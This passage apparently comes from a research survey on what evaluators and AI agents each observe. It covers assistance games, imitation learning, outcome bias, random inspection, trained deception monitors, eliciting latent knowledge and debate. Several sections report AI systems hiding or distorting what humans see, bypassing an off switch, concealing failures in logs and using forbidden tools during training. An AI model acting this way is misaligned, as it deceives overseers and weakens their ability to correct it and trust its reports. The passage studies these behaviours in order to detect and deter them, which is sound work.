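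Emmons and colleagues prove that an AI never needs to interfere with what the human sees if it has no private information, meaning that she can work out the AI's observations from her own. An AI that has private information may need to hide things to pass it on. Suppose the human asks for a list of available CUDA versions. Only the AI knows which are compatible with her other software, and it can influence her only by removing versions from the list. If it removes nothing and one of four listed versions is compatible, she picks the right one a quarter of the time. If it removes the incompatible ones, she always picks a version that works. Every optimal pair of policies in this game includes interference.

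The human in this example can take the list at face value and choose anything on it without having to understand what the AI is doing.

Despite appearances, this is consistent with the principle that free information never hurts a lone decision-maker who uses it properly, once the AI's policy is considered as a whole. Removing a single name from the list destroys information about which versions are available. But the AI removes exactly the incompatible versions, so a human who knows this policy can learn from the shortened list which versions will work, and she could not have learned this from the full list.

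Emmons and colleagues therefore define interference by policies as well. A policy interferes if another policy would have the same effects on the state and reward but give the human strictly more information, assuming she knows which policy the AI is following. They prove that every partially observable assistance game has an optimal pair of policies without this kind of interference. As in Blackwell's theorem, the human can add any missing noise herself, so replacing an interfering policy with a more informative one need not lower the payoff.

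The AI also doesn't need to interfere with individual observations if it can tell the human what it knows. Emmons and colleagues doubt that this solves the problem in practice, because reading messages takes time and effort and people may misunderstand them.

### Learning what she wants and making her choice easier

An AI may also interfere with what a human sees in order to learn her preferences. Suppose she has to choose one of two computers for a job. She cares a lot about whether a computer is built around graphics processors (GPUs) or ordinary processors (CPUs), and a little about which company made the CPU. The AI knows neither preference, and it will later have to choose between a GPU machine and a CPU machine on her behalf. If both of the computers in front of her are CPU machines, the AI can make one look like a GPU machine and learn from her choice which type she prefers.

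In the version that Emmons and colleagues formalise, the right machine is worth 1 when she chooses it and 10 when the AI does. If both machines are CPU machines and the AI shows them as they are, she picks her favourite brand, which is worth 1. The AI then has to guess which type she prefers, which is worth 5 on average if both preferences are equally likely, so the total is 6. If the AI disguises one machine as the other type, she picks her favourite brand only by chance, which is worth 0.5 on average. But the AI learns from her choice which type she prefers, so its own choice is worth 10 and the total is 10.5.

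This is interference at the level of whole policies. The theorem still holds, because another optimal pair of policies avoids interference. When both machines have CPUs, the human could ignore the brands and pick the first machine if she prefers GPUs and the second if she prefers CPUs. But she and the AI would have to agree on this code beforehand, and she would have to follow it against her immediate interest. Emmons and colleagues consider this implausible. If she can tell the AI what she prefers and the AI can tell her what it knows, no interference is necessary.

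The remaining incentive arises when the human makes mistakes. Suppose she chooses between two options for a command. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. The AI can give her the full manual, which lists the exact values, or a summary, which shows only which option is better. With only the summary, she expects the better option to be worth 4. She chooses according to the Boltzmann formula with $\beta = 1$.

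| What the AI shows | Difference between the options | Chance of a mistake | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full manual | 7 | 0.1% | 6.99 |
| Full manual | 1 | 26.9% | 0.73 |
| Summary | 4 | 1.8% | 3.93 |

With the full manual, she averages about 3.86, slightly less than with the summary. The summary replaces an easy choice and a hard one with two fairly easy ones. Neither player has private information here, so the summary helps only because she makes errors.

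In this model, the most error-prone people do better with the manual than with the summary. If $\beta$ is 0.1, she averages about 2.60 with the manual and 2.39 with the summary, because her choices are so erratic that she benefits more from learning when one option is worth 7. Emmons and colleagues prove that additional information never reduces the payoff when $\beta$ is small enough.

The example is a weak argument for short documents. People misread real manuals because they are long and complicated, but in the Boltzmann formula the chance of a mistake depends only on how much the options differ in value, not on the manual's length.

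### How much to hide

Emmons and colleagues simulated the trade-off between conveying information and destroying it. A human chooses one of five products. Each product's value is the sum of two random numbers between 0 and 1. The human sees one number for every product, and the AI sees the other number for some products. The AI can communicate only by hiding products, and it hides those that look worst given what it knows. The human then chooses among the rest by the Boltzmann formula.

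Each setting had 30,000 trials. When the human chose almost at random, the AI did best by hiding four products, which made the choice for her. As her choices became more accurate, hiding products wasted more of what she knew. The AI gained more from hiding products when it had more private information. When it had none, each hidden product lowered the payoff.

For a human who never makes a mistake, one can work out the average payoffs exactly:

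| Products hidden | AI sees no numbers | AI sees two | AI sees five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.30 | 1.35 | 1.38 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.33 | 1.42 |
| 3 | 1.17 | 1.29 | 1.42 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.21 | 1.33 |

When the AI sees all five of its numbers, hiding two or three products is best. If the players could pool their information and pick the best product, they would average about 1.48. Hiding products recovers somewhat more than half of what they lose by being unable to talk. These simulations use a formula in place of a human, so the results illustrate the theory but don't show how people would respond.

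### Why "interference" and not "deception"

Emmons and colleagues avoid calling it deception when an AI makes a CPU machine look like a GPU machine, because a human who knows the AI's policy and how the environment works can still form calibrated beliefs. She treats the AI's behaviour as part of the process that produces her observations and applies Bayes' rule. If she does this correctly, the AI's interference makes her less certain, but the things she considers 70% likely are still true 70% of the time.

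She can also manage with less knowledge. If the AI's policy changes between rounds, knowing the initial policy and the rule by which it changes is enough. If she is unsure of the policy, a calibrated probability distribution over the possible policies is enough.

Calibration is compatible with the example of the two computers. A human who knew the AI's policy would realise that a display of one GPU machine and one CPU machine may be true or false. When it is false, she can learn nothing about the brands from the labels, so she would still do best to pick the machine with the label she prefers, and the AI would learn what it needs to know.

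A user who doesn't know the AI's policy falsely believes that a GPU machine exists. Her belief serves a purpose other than the truth, so it fits the definition of deception that Lang and colleagues use. The same action can therefore be interference towards one person and deception towards another, depending on what each knows about the AI. Lang and colleagues' apparent return also equals the true return on average when the evaluator knows the policy, but they call this condition unrealistic. Emmons and colleagues suggest that future systems could tell users when they interfere and let users override it.

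### How much depends on the assumptions

Both players in these games maximise the same payoff. Garber and colleagues warn that the model's payoff function may not capture everything the human cares about, so the optimal policies may not be the ones she would want. Some errors matter little. Suppose that running legacy code that fails on version 2.0 really loses more than the 1 the AI assumes, and that the human knows the true figure and the AI's policy. Until the true loss exceeds 8, running legacy code without asking is still better than always waiting. Above 8, it is worse, and the human never gets the chance to stop the AI.

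Shared goals are also hard to verify from outside. An AI that bypasses the off switch because it knows the code is safe may leave the same record as one that does so because its goals conflict with the human's. The theory shows that bypassing the switch doesn't prove a conflict, but it doesn't give the human a way to tell the two cases apart.

The games also assume that both players know the rules, including the possible states, their probabilities and the payoffs. They differ in how much the human must know about the AI's policy. In the file deletion game and the game with the list of CUDA versions, she can ignore the policy and still play perfectly. In the warehouse, the accident happens because she doesn't understand what a request means.

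According to Garber and colleagues, Freedman and Gleave showed in 2022 that the off-switch result also requires that asking for feedback not lower the payoff. In the example with payoffs of 4 and −6, waiting yields 1.2 more on average than acting, so an AI that shares the human's goals should act without consulting her if doing so would lower the payoff by more than 1.2. In the file deletion game, the average payoff is 1/2 if the AI never waits and 7/4 if it waits when the code is modern. Since the code is modern half the time, the AI should stop waiting if each consultation lowers the payoff by more than 2.5.

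The assumption of coordinated optimal play is harder to satisfy. Finding an optimal pair of policies is computationally hard even in the one-step off-switch game. Garber and colleagues also cite experiments in which people who couldn't coordinate beforehand thought only one or two steps ahead about what others would do.

Two players may also follow strategies from different optimal pairs. In another of Garber and colleagues' examples, there are two hidden numbers, each equally likely to be 1 or 2. The human sees one and the AI sees the other. The action is worth 2 if the numbers differ and −1 if they match. In one optimal pair, the AI acts when it sees 1 and lets the human decide when it sees 2, and she allows the action only when she sees 1. The other optimal pair swaps the roles of 1 and 2. Both pairs average 3/4. If the AI follows its strategy from one pair and the human follows hers from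 the other, the average is 0, which is worse than the 1/2 they would average if the AI always acted without consulting her.

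## When the evaluator sees more than the agent

An evaluator may also know more than the agent did when it acted. She may judge a decision after seeing its consequences, train a robot in a simulator that records the exact position of every object, or be an expert with knowledge that the learner lacks. This extra information makes her less likely to miss a failure, but she may reward or demonstrate behaviour that makes sense only for someone who has it.

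### An expert who can see the tiger

In the tiger problem, a tiger is equally likely to be behind either of two doors. An agent can listen for a growl, for a reward of −1, or open a door, for 10 if it is safe and −100 if the tiger is behind it. An expert who can see the tiger always opens the safe door, so she never listens. Over many rounds, she opens each door about half the time. A learner that copies her without seeing the tiger therefore opens a door at random and averages −45, the same as any agent that opens a door without listening first. More demonstrations would not help, because none of them includes listening. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) uses the same example.

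The learner could instead listen until one side leads by two growls. After each pair of growls, it either has a lead of two or is level again. The two growls agree with probability $0.85^2 + 0.15^2 = 0.745$, so it needs $1/0.745$ pairs on average, or about 2.7 listens. A lead of two points to the right door 97% of the time, so the average return is

$$0.97 \times 10 - 0.03 \times 100 - 2.7 \approx 4$$

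The expert earns 55 more than the learner that copies her. The learner's poorer view accounts for at most 6 of this, because the learner could have come within 6 of her by listening. The remaining 49 or more is due to copying.

*Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020) calls the difference between the two policies the imitation gap. It shows that a learner with history $h$ ends up averaging the expert's choices over the states it can't tell apart:

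$$\pi_{\text{copy}}(a \mid h) = \sum_s P(s \mid h)\, \pi_{\text{expert}}(a \mid s)$$

This can be a bad policy even when there is no information to gather. *Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability* (2025) describes a version of the problem without listening, in which the copy picks a door at random and earns 0.75 on average. Rewards of 2 for correctly choosing the left door, 1 for correctly choosing the right door, and 0 for a mistake would give this average. With those rewards, a learner that always opened the left door would earn 1 on average.

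### Rewarding results and grading actions

An evaluator who sees everything can safely reward the agent with the true return of each run. The average reward of a policy is then exactly $J(\pi)$, so the policy that maximises it is the best one the agent can follow with its own observations. A single round can mislead, because a lucky guess returns 10, more than the 8 an agent can get after listening twice, and a careful listener still meets the tiger in 3% of rounds. Averaged over many rounds, listening returns 49 more than guessing.

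If she instead grades each action by whether it was the best one in the true state, listening never gets a good grade, while opening a door at random gets one half the time. A learner that picks the best-graded action at each moment therefore opens a door without listening first.

She could use a finer grade, the return that would follow if the agent knew the state from the next step on. Listening then scores $-1 + 10 = 9$, while opening a door at the start averages −45. The agent listens until it has heard three more growls from one side than the other, when opening the door on the quieter side averages 9.4. This policy happens to work well, but the grade gives listening no credit for the information in the growl. Suppose the agent can also wait, for a reward of −0.5, and hear nothing. Waiting scores 9.5, so the agent waits at the start, learns nothing and keeps waiting forever.

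This grading rule is called QMDP. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) reports that earlier work proved that a learner with access to its history converges to QMDP when it can consult a better-informed expert during its own runs. *Data-driven Planning via Imitation Learning* (2017) reports that QMDP does well when the agent's uncertainty disappears regardless of its actions. QMDP fails for a robot that has to find a door and could locate it by flipping a switch. An expert who knows where the door is has no reason to touch the switch, so the robot searches blindly.

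One remedy is to combine the expert's advice with rewards for results. *TGRL* (2023) points out that such rewards give the learner a reason to depart from the expert's advice when it needs information the expert already has.

### Training with a better-informed critic

A simulator's full state can also help to train an agent without telling it what to do. Actor-critic methods train two models together. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates the return still to come, $V$. After each step, the training rule computes

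$$\delta = r + \gamma V(\text{next}) - V(\text{now})$$

and makes the action more likely if $\delta$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. The finished agent needs only the actor, so the critic can use information that the agent will never have.

In *Asymmetric Actor Critic for Image-Based Robot Learning* (2017), Pinto, Andrychowicz and colleagues gave the critic the simulator's full state and the actor only camera images. They ran the policy on a real robot arm without further training. The robot succeeded in all five attempts at each of three tasks: picking up a block, pushing it forward and moving it to a target. With a critic that received only images, it never succeeded. The robot also failed every time when the researchers kept the full-state critic but left out either a technique for learning from failed attempts or random variation in the simulated scenes, so the critic alone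 did not explain the success.

Pinto and colleagues also trained a policy to copy an expert that saw the full state. The policy learned faster at first but levelled off at a lower reward in simulation. On the real robot, it succeeded in three of five attempts at picking and none at the other tasks. They suggest that the expert may have relied on information missing from the images.

Baisero and Amato (2021) object in *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* that these tests hardly involved partial observability, because each image showed almost the whole workspace. If so, missing information is a less convincing explanation for the copy's poor results, although the expert could see speeds, which a single image does not show.

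Their main argument is that a critic that uses only the state gives biased training signals when the agent has to gather information. The state determines what the environment will do, but the agent's next action depends on its history. In the tiger problem, the state is the tiger's location, which listening doesn't change, so a critic that uses only the state gives the same estimate before and after the agent hears a growl.

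Suppose the agent can wait for −0.5 and currently listens until one side leads by two. Without discounting, the expected return is 4 before the first growl and 5 after it. The average $\delta$ at the start of a round is then:

| What the critic uses | Listening | Waiting |
|---|---|---|
| State only | −1 | −0.5 |
| History only | 0 | −0.5 |
| History and state | 0 | −0.5 |

With the state-only critic, training shifts the agent from listening to waiting, although waiting only wastes 0.5. The other two critics correctly favour listening.

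Baisero and Amato prove that adding the history removes the bias. For every history $h$,

$$V(h) = \mathbb{E}_{s \mid h}\big[V(h, s)\big]$$

After one growl in the tiger problem, $V(h, s)$ is about 8.1 if the growl came from the tiger's door and −12.6 if it came from the other one. These cases have probabilities 0.85 and 0.15, so the two values average to 5, the value of the history alone. A value that depends only on the state is provably not well defined in general when the policy depends on history, because the state does not determine how likely each history is without some reference to time.

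The experiments compared the critics on eight navigation tasks, with 20 runs for each configuration. In two of the tasks, the agent reaches a fork between heaven and hell and can find out which way to go only by visiting a priest first. Only the agents whose critic used both history and state learned to do this. The state-only critic was competitive on one task and failed or did worse on the other seven.

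The history alone gives the correct average, so it is less obvious why the state helps at all. Baisero and Amato conjecture that it saves the critic from having to learn a useful summary of the history. In theory, any state drawn at random from the agent's belief would work as well as the true one.

*A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan, 2025) gives a more precise answer for critics that are linear in fixed features. A practical agent has limited memory, so it may treat different histories as the same. This adds terms to the paper's bound on the error after a finite amount of training, and the paper shows that giving the critic access to the state eliminates them.

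A drawback of a critic with both history and state is that its estimates vary with a state the agent can't see. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) finds that such a critic has the most variance in theory. In experiments with several agents, however, it performed about as well as simpler critics in most environments and usually better in complicated or less observable ones.

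*Memory-State Critic for Asymmetric Actor-Critic with Application to Vision-Based Pursuit-Evasion* (2026) proves that a critic can avoid bias using only the state and the policy's memory, rather than the full history, because the policy acts only on its memory. In a pursuit between two quadrotor drones, this critic learned faster than one with a separate encoding of the history. It had a slight advantage over a state-only critic in the arena with walls, so the state-only critic's bias can be small in practice. *Reinformed Dreamer* (2026) notes that there is no detailed theory of why extra information helps agents that learn a model of their world.

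### Mistaking one's own actions for an expert's

A learner that copies a better-informed expert may also draw false conclusions from its own behaviour. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, give the example of two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. The expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box, so anyone who watches her choose can infer where it is. A model trained to predict her choices opens a box at random when it acts by itself. If it then treats its own choice as hers, it predicts with certainty that the prize is inside. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion.

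They use five slot machines to show how the error builds up over time. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which is best and plays it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. When the model plays a machine and treats its own choice as the expert's, the odds that this machine is the best, rather than any particular other one, rise by a factor of $0.6/0.1 = 6$. If the machine then doesn't pay out, the odds fall by a factor of only $0.75/0.25 = 3$, so a failed play still doubles them. In two of the three runs they print, the model settled on a bad machine.

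To fix this, the model must update its beliefs only on the results of its actions, not on the fact that it chose them. It then explores the machines and comes to favour the best one. To train a model to do this, Ortega and colleagues let it act while an expert who knows the hidden state names the action she would have taken. They score the model on the probability it gave to her action, but continue the run with the model's action. Recorded demonstrations are generally not enough, however many there are, because they don't show what the expert would have done after the model's mistakes.

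Swamy and colleagues prove that with this kind of training, the learner's average reward approaches the expert's over a long run if the learner's history eventually reveals what the expert knows and its early mistakes do no lasting damage. A learner that trains only on recordings may never catch up. In their slot-machine experiments, a small change in the noise could make such a learner go from matching the expert to repeating its first random choice for 2,000 steps.

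In another test, simulated robots had to run at a target speed that only the expert knew. Letting the learner see its last five steps made it perform worse on average when it trained only on recordings, but caused no sharp drop when the expert corrected it during its own runs. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) derives the theoretical results from a more general account that also covers hidden information that changes during a run.

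The learner gets some information from every play of a slot machine, even if it is only trying to copy the expert. In the tiger problem, the learner hears a growl only if it listens, and the expert never advises listening. Correcting the learner during its own runs therefore doesn't solve the tiger problem.

A similar difficulty may arise when a language model learns from a copy of itself that has seen the solution. The review *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026) reports that this training lowered the scores of models that reason at length by up to 17%, but helped models tuned to follow instructions. It suggests that the copy stops hesitating because it has the answer. The model learning from it may still need to hesitate and check its work, much as the agent needs to listen.

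Seeing the solution doesn't necessarily make the copy a better guide either. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) had teachers choose how to continue from points where an attempt had gone wrong. Seeing the solution raised the later success rate from 57.4% to 63.1% for a model with 1.7 billion parameters, but made no reliable difference for models with 4 and 8 billion. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that teachers that saw a worked solution to an unrelated problem were more useful on average than those that saw only the correct answer. Some of the benefit of a full solution may therefore come from its example of how to reason.

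### Judging a decision by its result

People who know how a decision turned out find it hard to judge the decision as if they didn't. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, tested this in five experiments. They gave participants the result along with all the relevant information the decision-maker had, so participants could learn nothing more from the result about what the decision-maker knew.

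In the first experiment, 20 students rated medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician went ahead with a heart operation that had an 8% risk of death. The average rating was 0.85 when the patient survived and −0.05 when he died. Across all matched cases, success raised the rating by 0.70. The researchers asked the last eight students whether results should count, and seven said no, but their ratings showed the same bias.

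A participant might still suspect that the physician knew something more, so the third experiment used gambles on a fair roulette wheel. A man who gave up a certain \$200 for an 80% chance of \$300 received an average rating of 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost, on a scale from −30 to 30. Even when he declined the gamble, its result affected his rating, which averaged 15.1 if he would have lost and 9.3 if he would have won.

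In the first four experiments, each participant saw the same decision with both good and bad results, which might have suggested that results mattered. In the fifth, each of 111 students saw only one version. Another student drew a card from a deck of unknown composition and then switched to an ordinary deck. A red card won money for both the participant and the other student. Switching makes more sense after a loss, because a losing card is evidence that the first deck is bad. But after wins, 13 of 29 participants became more willing to let the other student decide for them and 1 became less willing. After losses, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

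Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated the first experiment with 692 people online in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) and reached the same conclusion.

When an evaluator doesn't know what the decision-maker knew, the result is evidence about it, and Baron and Hershey don't claim that evaluators should always ignore results. Suppose that half of all agents guess in the tiger problem and half listen for a lead of two, and the evaluator sees only what was behind the door each agent opened. Guessers meet the tiger 50% of the time and listeners 3%, so 94% of the agents that meet it are guessers. A success is weaker evidence, since 34% of successful agents are guessers.

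If the evaluator has a record of the growls, the result adds nothing to her judgement of that decision. An agent that heard two growls on the left and opened the right door chose well, even if the tiger was behind it. When a decision turns out badly, Baron and Hershey recommend reviewing it from the decision-maker's position at the time. The evaluator should then ignore what the agent could not have known, but not what it could easily have found out. Not knowing where the tiger was doesn't excuse an agent that opened a door without listening.

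The evaluator should use everything she knows to measure the harm, decide what to do next or estimate a policy's average performance. An expert who teaches by example has to set aside the most knowledge. She must listen for growls although she can see the tiger, and then open the door that is more likely to be safe, given the growls, even in the 3% of rounds when she can see the tiger behind it.

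## Giving the evaluator more to see

If a CUDA log shows no errors, an evaluator can check for a hidden failure by inspecting the machine, asking the agent, bringing in a second agent that has a reason to contradict the first, or waiting to see whether the machine has problems.

Sometimes an evaluator only needs the right documents. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) gives the example of a language model checking another model's answer about the cost of adding a second floor to a house. The checker caught an error only when it also received the three source passages, one of which gave a price range. The paper also finds that feedback from a judge without the source material can be worse than no feedback. Often, though, the missing information is harder to supply, or supplying it every time would take too many resources.

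### Occasional inspection

Suppose an agent gains $g$ by cheating, the evaluator inspects each run with probability $q$, and an agent that she catches loses $F$. Cheating changes the agent's expected payoff by $g - qF$, so it doesn't pay if

$$qF > g$$

With a gain of 10 and a 5% chance of inspection, the penalty must exceed $10/0.05 = 200$. If she also takes back the gain, the fine on top of that must exceed 190.

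Inspectors' mistakes raise the penalty she needs. If an inspection catches a cheat with probability $d$ and wrongly condemns an honest agent with probability $f$, the condition becomes $q(d - f)F > g$. With $d = 0.8$ and $f = 0.1$, the penalty must exceed about 286, and an honest agent then loses about 1.4 per run on average. If inspections condemn honest agents as often as cheats, no penalty is large enough.

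In the CUDA example with $p = 0.5$, $r = 1$ and $p_H = 0.5$, the evaluator rates a visible failure at −4 and a silent log at −2, so the agent gains 2 by hiding a failure. If an inspection exposes the hidden failure, her rating falls from −2 to the true value of −5, and the agent loses 3. To deter hiding, she would have to inspect more than two thirds of silent logs. If she adds a penalty that brings the loss above 40, inspecting 5% of them is enough.

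An employer can't fine a worker more than he owns. If the largest possible fine is 50 and the worker gains 10 each time he cheats, the employer has to inspect more than 20% of his work to make cheating unprofitable. A developer can set a penalty of any size in a training reward, but an agent learns slowly from rare, large penalties. If the developer inspects 5% of runs, an agent that cheats in 20 runs has a 36% chance of escaping inspection in all of them, and each uninspected run reinforces the cheating.

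The evaluator also has to keep inspecting after the cheating stops, even though inspections no longer find anything. Suppose she decides each time whether to inspect, an inspection lowers her payoff by 1, and catching a cheat raises it by 20. In equilibrium, the agent cheats in 5% of runs, which makes her indifferent about inspecting, and she inspects with probability $g/F$, which makes the agent indifferent about cheating. A larger penalty makes her inspect less often but leaves the cheating rate at 5%. A developer can avoid this problem by building random inspections into an automated training procedure.

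In the economist Robert Townsend's *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (1979), whether the agent is inspected depends on his own report. Only the borrower knows how much his project has earned, but the lender can pay to verify the amount. Suppose the project earns 40 or 200 with equal probability, an audit costs the lender 10, and she has to get back 100 on average. If she never audited, he would always report 40. She therefore offers an ordinary loan with bankruptcy, in which he repays a fixed 170 unless he reports 40, in which case she audits him and takes everything the project earned. Her average income after audit costs is $(170 + 40 - 10)/2 = 100$.

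Townsend also showed that random audits can be cheaper. If the lender audits 80% of low reports and takes everything from a borrower who has lied, a repayment of 168 is enough. When the project has earned 200, a lie would save the borrower 128 but risk the 160 he would keep if he weren't audited. His expected loss is $0.8 \times 160 = 128$, so he gains nothing on average by lying. All the borrowers she audits have therefore reported low earnings truthfully. If she concluded that the audits were pointless and stopped them, she would start to receive false reports.

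Townsend's borrower profits from reporting too little, so the lender checks low reports. The agent in the CUDA example benefits from hiding failures, so its evaluator should check logs that show no failure and can accept a reported failure without checking it.

Inspection works only for hidden actions and states that leave a trace the inspector can read, and it may come too late to prevent harm.

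### A monitor that reads the whole record

Li and colleagues replace the human inspector with a trained one. Their game has an agent, a monitor and a fixed verifier. The agent produces a trajectory $\tau$ and receives a reward $R_{\text{obs}}$ that depends only on what the evaluator sees. The monitor reads the whole trajectory and writes a critique, which either accuses the agent of a specific deception or reports that there is none. The verifier gives the critique a score $V$:

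- $+c$ for a correct accusation
- $0$ for a correct report that there is no deception
- $-c$ for anything else, such as a false accusation or a missed deception

The monitor maximises $V$, and the agent maximises $R_{\text{obs}} - \lambda V$, where $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty.

In equilibrium, the monitor writes the best critique for every possible trajectory, and the agent chooses the best policy given that monitor. The monitor must cover even trajectories the agent never produces, because the agent stays honest only if the monitor would catch deception. Li and colleagues prove that every finite version of the game has such an equilibrium. They call an equilibrium faithful if the monitor is always right and the agent never deceives.

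A perfect verifier makes every equilibrium faithful under two further conditions. At least one truly optimal policy $\pi^*$ must be free of deception, and the penalty must be large enough. If $D(\pi)$ is the share of runs in which a policy deceives, and $\Delta(\pi)$ is again its evaluation error $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi)$, the second condition is

$$\lambda c\, D(\pi) > \Delta(\pi) - \Delta(\pi^*)$$

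for every deceptive policy $\pi$. This is the deterrence condition with an inspection of every run. In the CUDA example, the agent that discards errors hides a failure in half its runs and has an evaluation error of 1.5, while the honest agent has none. The condition therefore requires $\lambda c$ to exceed 3. A value above 2 would actually be enough, because the deceptive policy looks better by only 1. The condition is stricter than necessary because it ignores the true return that the deceptive policy gives up.

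A faithful agent may still choose a poor policy, because it picks the honest policy with the highest apparent return. In the NumPy example with $p_D = 0.1$, that policy is the verbose installation. It hides nothing, so the monitor has nothing to report and overjustification remains.

Real verifiers make mistakes. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest average error in the verifier's score on any input. A correct critique should score at least $c$ more than an incorrect one, and errors can reduce this gap by at most $2\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon < c/2$, the monitor therefore still does best by being right. The penalty must also be larger to make up for the errors.

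The monitor has to quote the suspicious behaviour and the evidence, and explain in one sentence why they amount to deception. A program checks that the quotations occur in the record, and a language model then judges whether the evidence supports the accusation. A false accusation lowers the monitor's reward but never raises the agent's. The monitor gets several rounds of training for each round the agent gets, so that it can keep up with changes in the agent's behaviour. Li and colleagues prove that an idealised version of this training converges to an equilibrium, but they describe convergence in practice as an open problem.

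They tested the method on three tasks. In the first, the agent answered questions with a search tool but also had access to a forbidden tool that gave the correct answer. In the second, a shopping task, it had access to two forbidden tools. In the third, a role-play, a private log recorded the agent's past misconduct, and a user asked about the consequences. The results below are for Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters.

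| Training | Correct answers without the forbidden tool | Successful purchases without forbidden tools | Deception in role-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.2% | 0.0% | 69.0% |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 0.0% | 0.0% | 30.9% |
| Fixed monitor, verdicts only | 35.1% | 76.6% | 80.1% |
| Fixed monitor, written critiques | 37.6% | 80.5% | 96.6% |
| Trained monitor | 47.4% | 85.9% | 7.2% |

With plain reinforcement learning, the agent learned to use the forbidden tool for almost every question, and the trained monitor stopped this. With a fixed verdict-only monitor, deception in the role-play fell early in training and then rose sharply. Averaged over three models, the trained monitor beat the best alternative by 15.3 percentage points on the questions, 39.8 on shopping and 26.0 in the role-play. Most of the shopping lead comes from the two smaller models, and the lead with Qwen3-8B was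 5.4 points. A monitor with only 3 billion parameters supervised Qwen3-8B about as well as the larger monitor did.

The role-play's reward model received the whole record, including the private log, so its errors came from limited skill and the task doesn't really test a gap in observation. In the other two tasks, the reward depended only on the result, so the evaluator did miss some of what the agent did. But the agent often didn't hide its misconduct. After plain reinforcement learning, Qwen3-8B used the forbidden tool for almost every question but presented the answer as an ordinary search result in only 5.2% of cases.

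The evidence about the verifier is also weaker than the theorem requires, because it consists of average error rates on a sample of cases rather than a bound on the worst-case error. Li and colleagues estimate $\varepsilon$ at between 0.18 and 0.49 times $c$, depending on which model serves as verifier, and the highest estimate is just below the limit of 0.5. These estimates equal twice the larger of the verifier's two error rates on the sample.

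The method also assumes that the record is complete. If two trajectories leave the same record, the monitor must treat them alike, however well it is trained. It can't detect actions or effects that the record leaves out, so it helps most when the evidence is recorded but the evaluator has no time to read it.

### Asking the agent

An agent may know things that no record shows. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu's report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021) illustrates this with an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI operates the vault and can predict what the cameras will show, but the owner sees only the footage. The footage may show the diamond because it is there, or because a thief has put a picture of it in front of the camera. The AI may be able to tell these cases apart, so the owner wants to ask it whether the diamond is safe and hear what it believes.

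She can train the AI to answer questions in cases where she knows the answer. But in those cases it would do equally well by reporting what it believes to be true or by reporting what a person who watched the footage would believe. These two rules give different answers only when the footage is misleading, which is when she needs the AI's help. The problem gets worse if she unknowingly includes misleading cases in the training. Suppose the footage fools her in 1% of the training cases. Truthful answers then match 99% of her verdicts, while the answers a viewer would give match all of them, so training favours giving the viewer's answers.

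Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalize the problem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the most probable one given the agent's beliefs. For example, an AI that receives readings of temperature, rainfall and wind may be asked whether the sun was shining. If it gives its best guess and is wrong, its answer is honest but not truthful. They prove that for a sufficiently capable agent with enough information, honest answers are also truthful. Developers can therefore encourage honesty by rewarding correct answers, but only on questions whose answers they can check.

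Their two negative results concern an agent that simulates its evaluator and answers as she would. If she makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict, every agent that does as well as possible on her feedback simulates her in this way. If she makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations, training may still produce a simulator.

The second result is narrower than the paper's title suggests. It shows only that a training method can't guarantee honesty if it doesn't favour one equally capable agent over another. As with the two hospitals, honest and dishonest agents leave the same training record. The theorem might not apply to a method that examines the model's internals or favours honest agents for some other reason. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent and the developers describe the world with the same variables. Without that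 assumption, it isn't clear what an honest answer would be.

Several groups have tried to read a model's knowledge from its internal activity. *Split Personality Training* (2026) reviews experiments in which simple classifiers recovered correct answers from this activity even when the model's output was wrong. Its own method trains a second persona within the model, with access to the same internal states. Classifiers trained on human labels raise the diamond owner's problem again, because they may have learned to detect what people would believe rather than what is true.

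*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) trains a model on feedback from evaluators of varying quality, tells the model how good each evaluator is, and then asks it to respond as if an ideal evaluator were judging the answer. This works only if the model extrapolates correctly beyond the best evaluator in its training.

Other work compares what models say they believe with what they do. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) proposes a test that predicts the true state from the agent's stated probability alone, then from that probability and the agent's action. If the action improves the prediction, the agent knows more than it has said. An agent in the tiger problem that always reports a belief of 0.5 but opens the safe door 97% of the time would fail this test. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) finds that for the best models, a single stated probability has over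 90% of the predictive value of a belief inferred from many responses. The probabilities that weaker models state are much poorer summaries of their beliefs.

These results are encouraging for questions that researchers can check. Testing a model's actions against its statements requires them to know the true state. A model could pass the test whenever they know it and still tell people what they would believe when they don't. Friedl and colleagues offer no solution to this problem. If one existed, asking the agent could reveal a state that left no external trace, but only if the agent knew about it.

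### Setting informed agents against each other

The evaluator can also ask two agents that both know what happened and reward each for contradicting the other. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question and a judge decides which is right, so each has a reason to bring up whatever the other leaves out.

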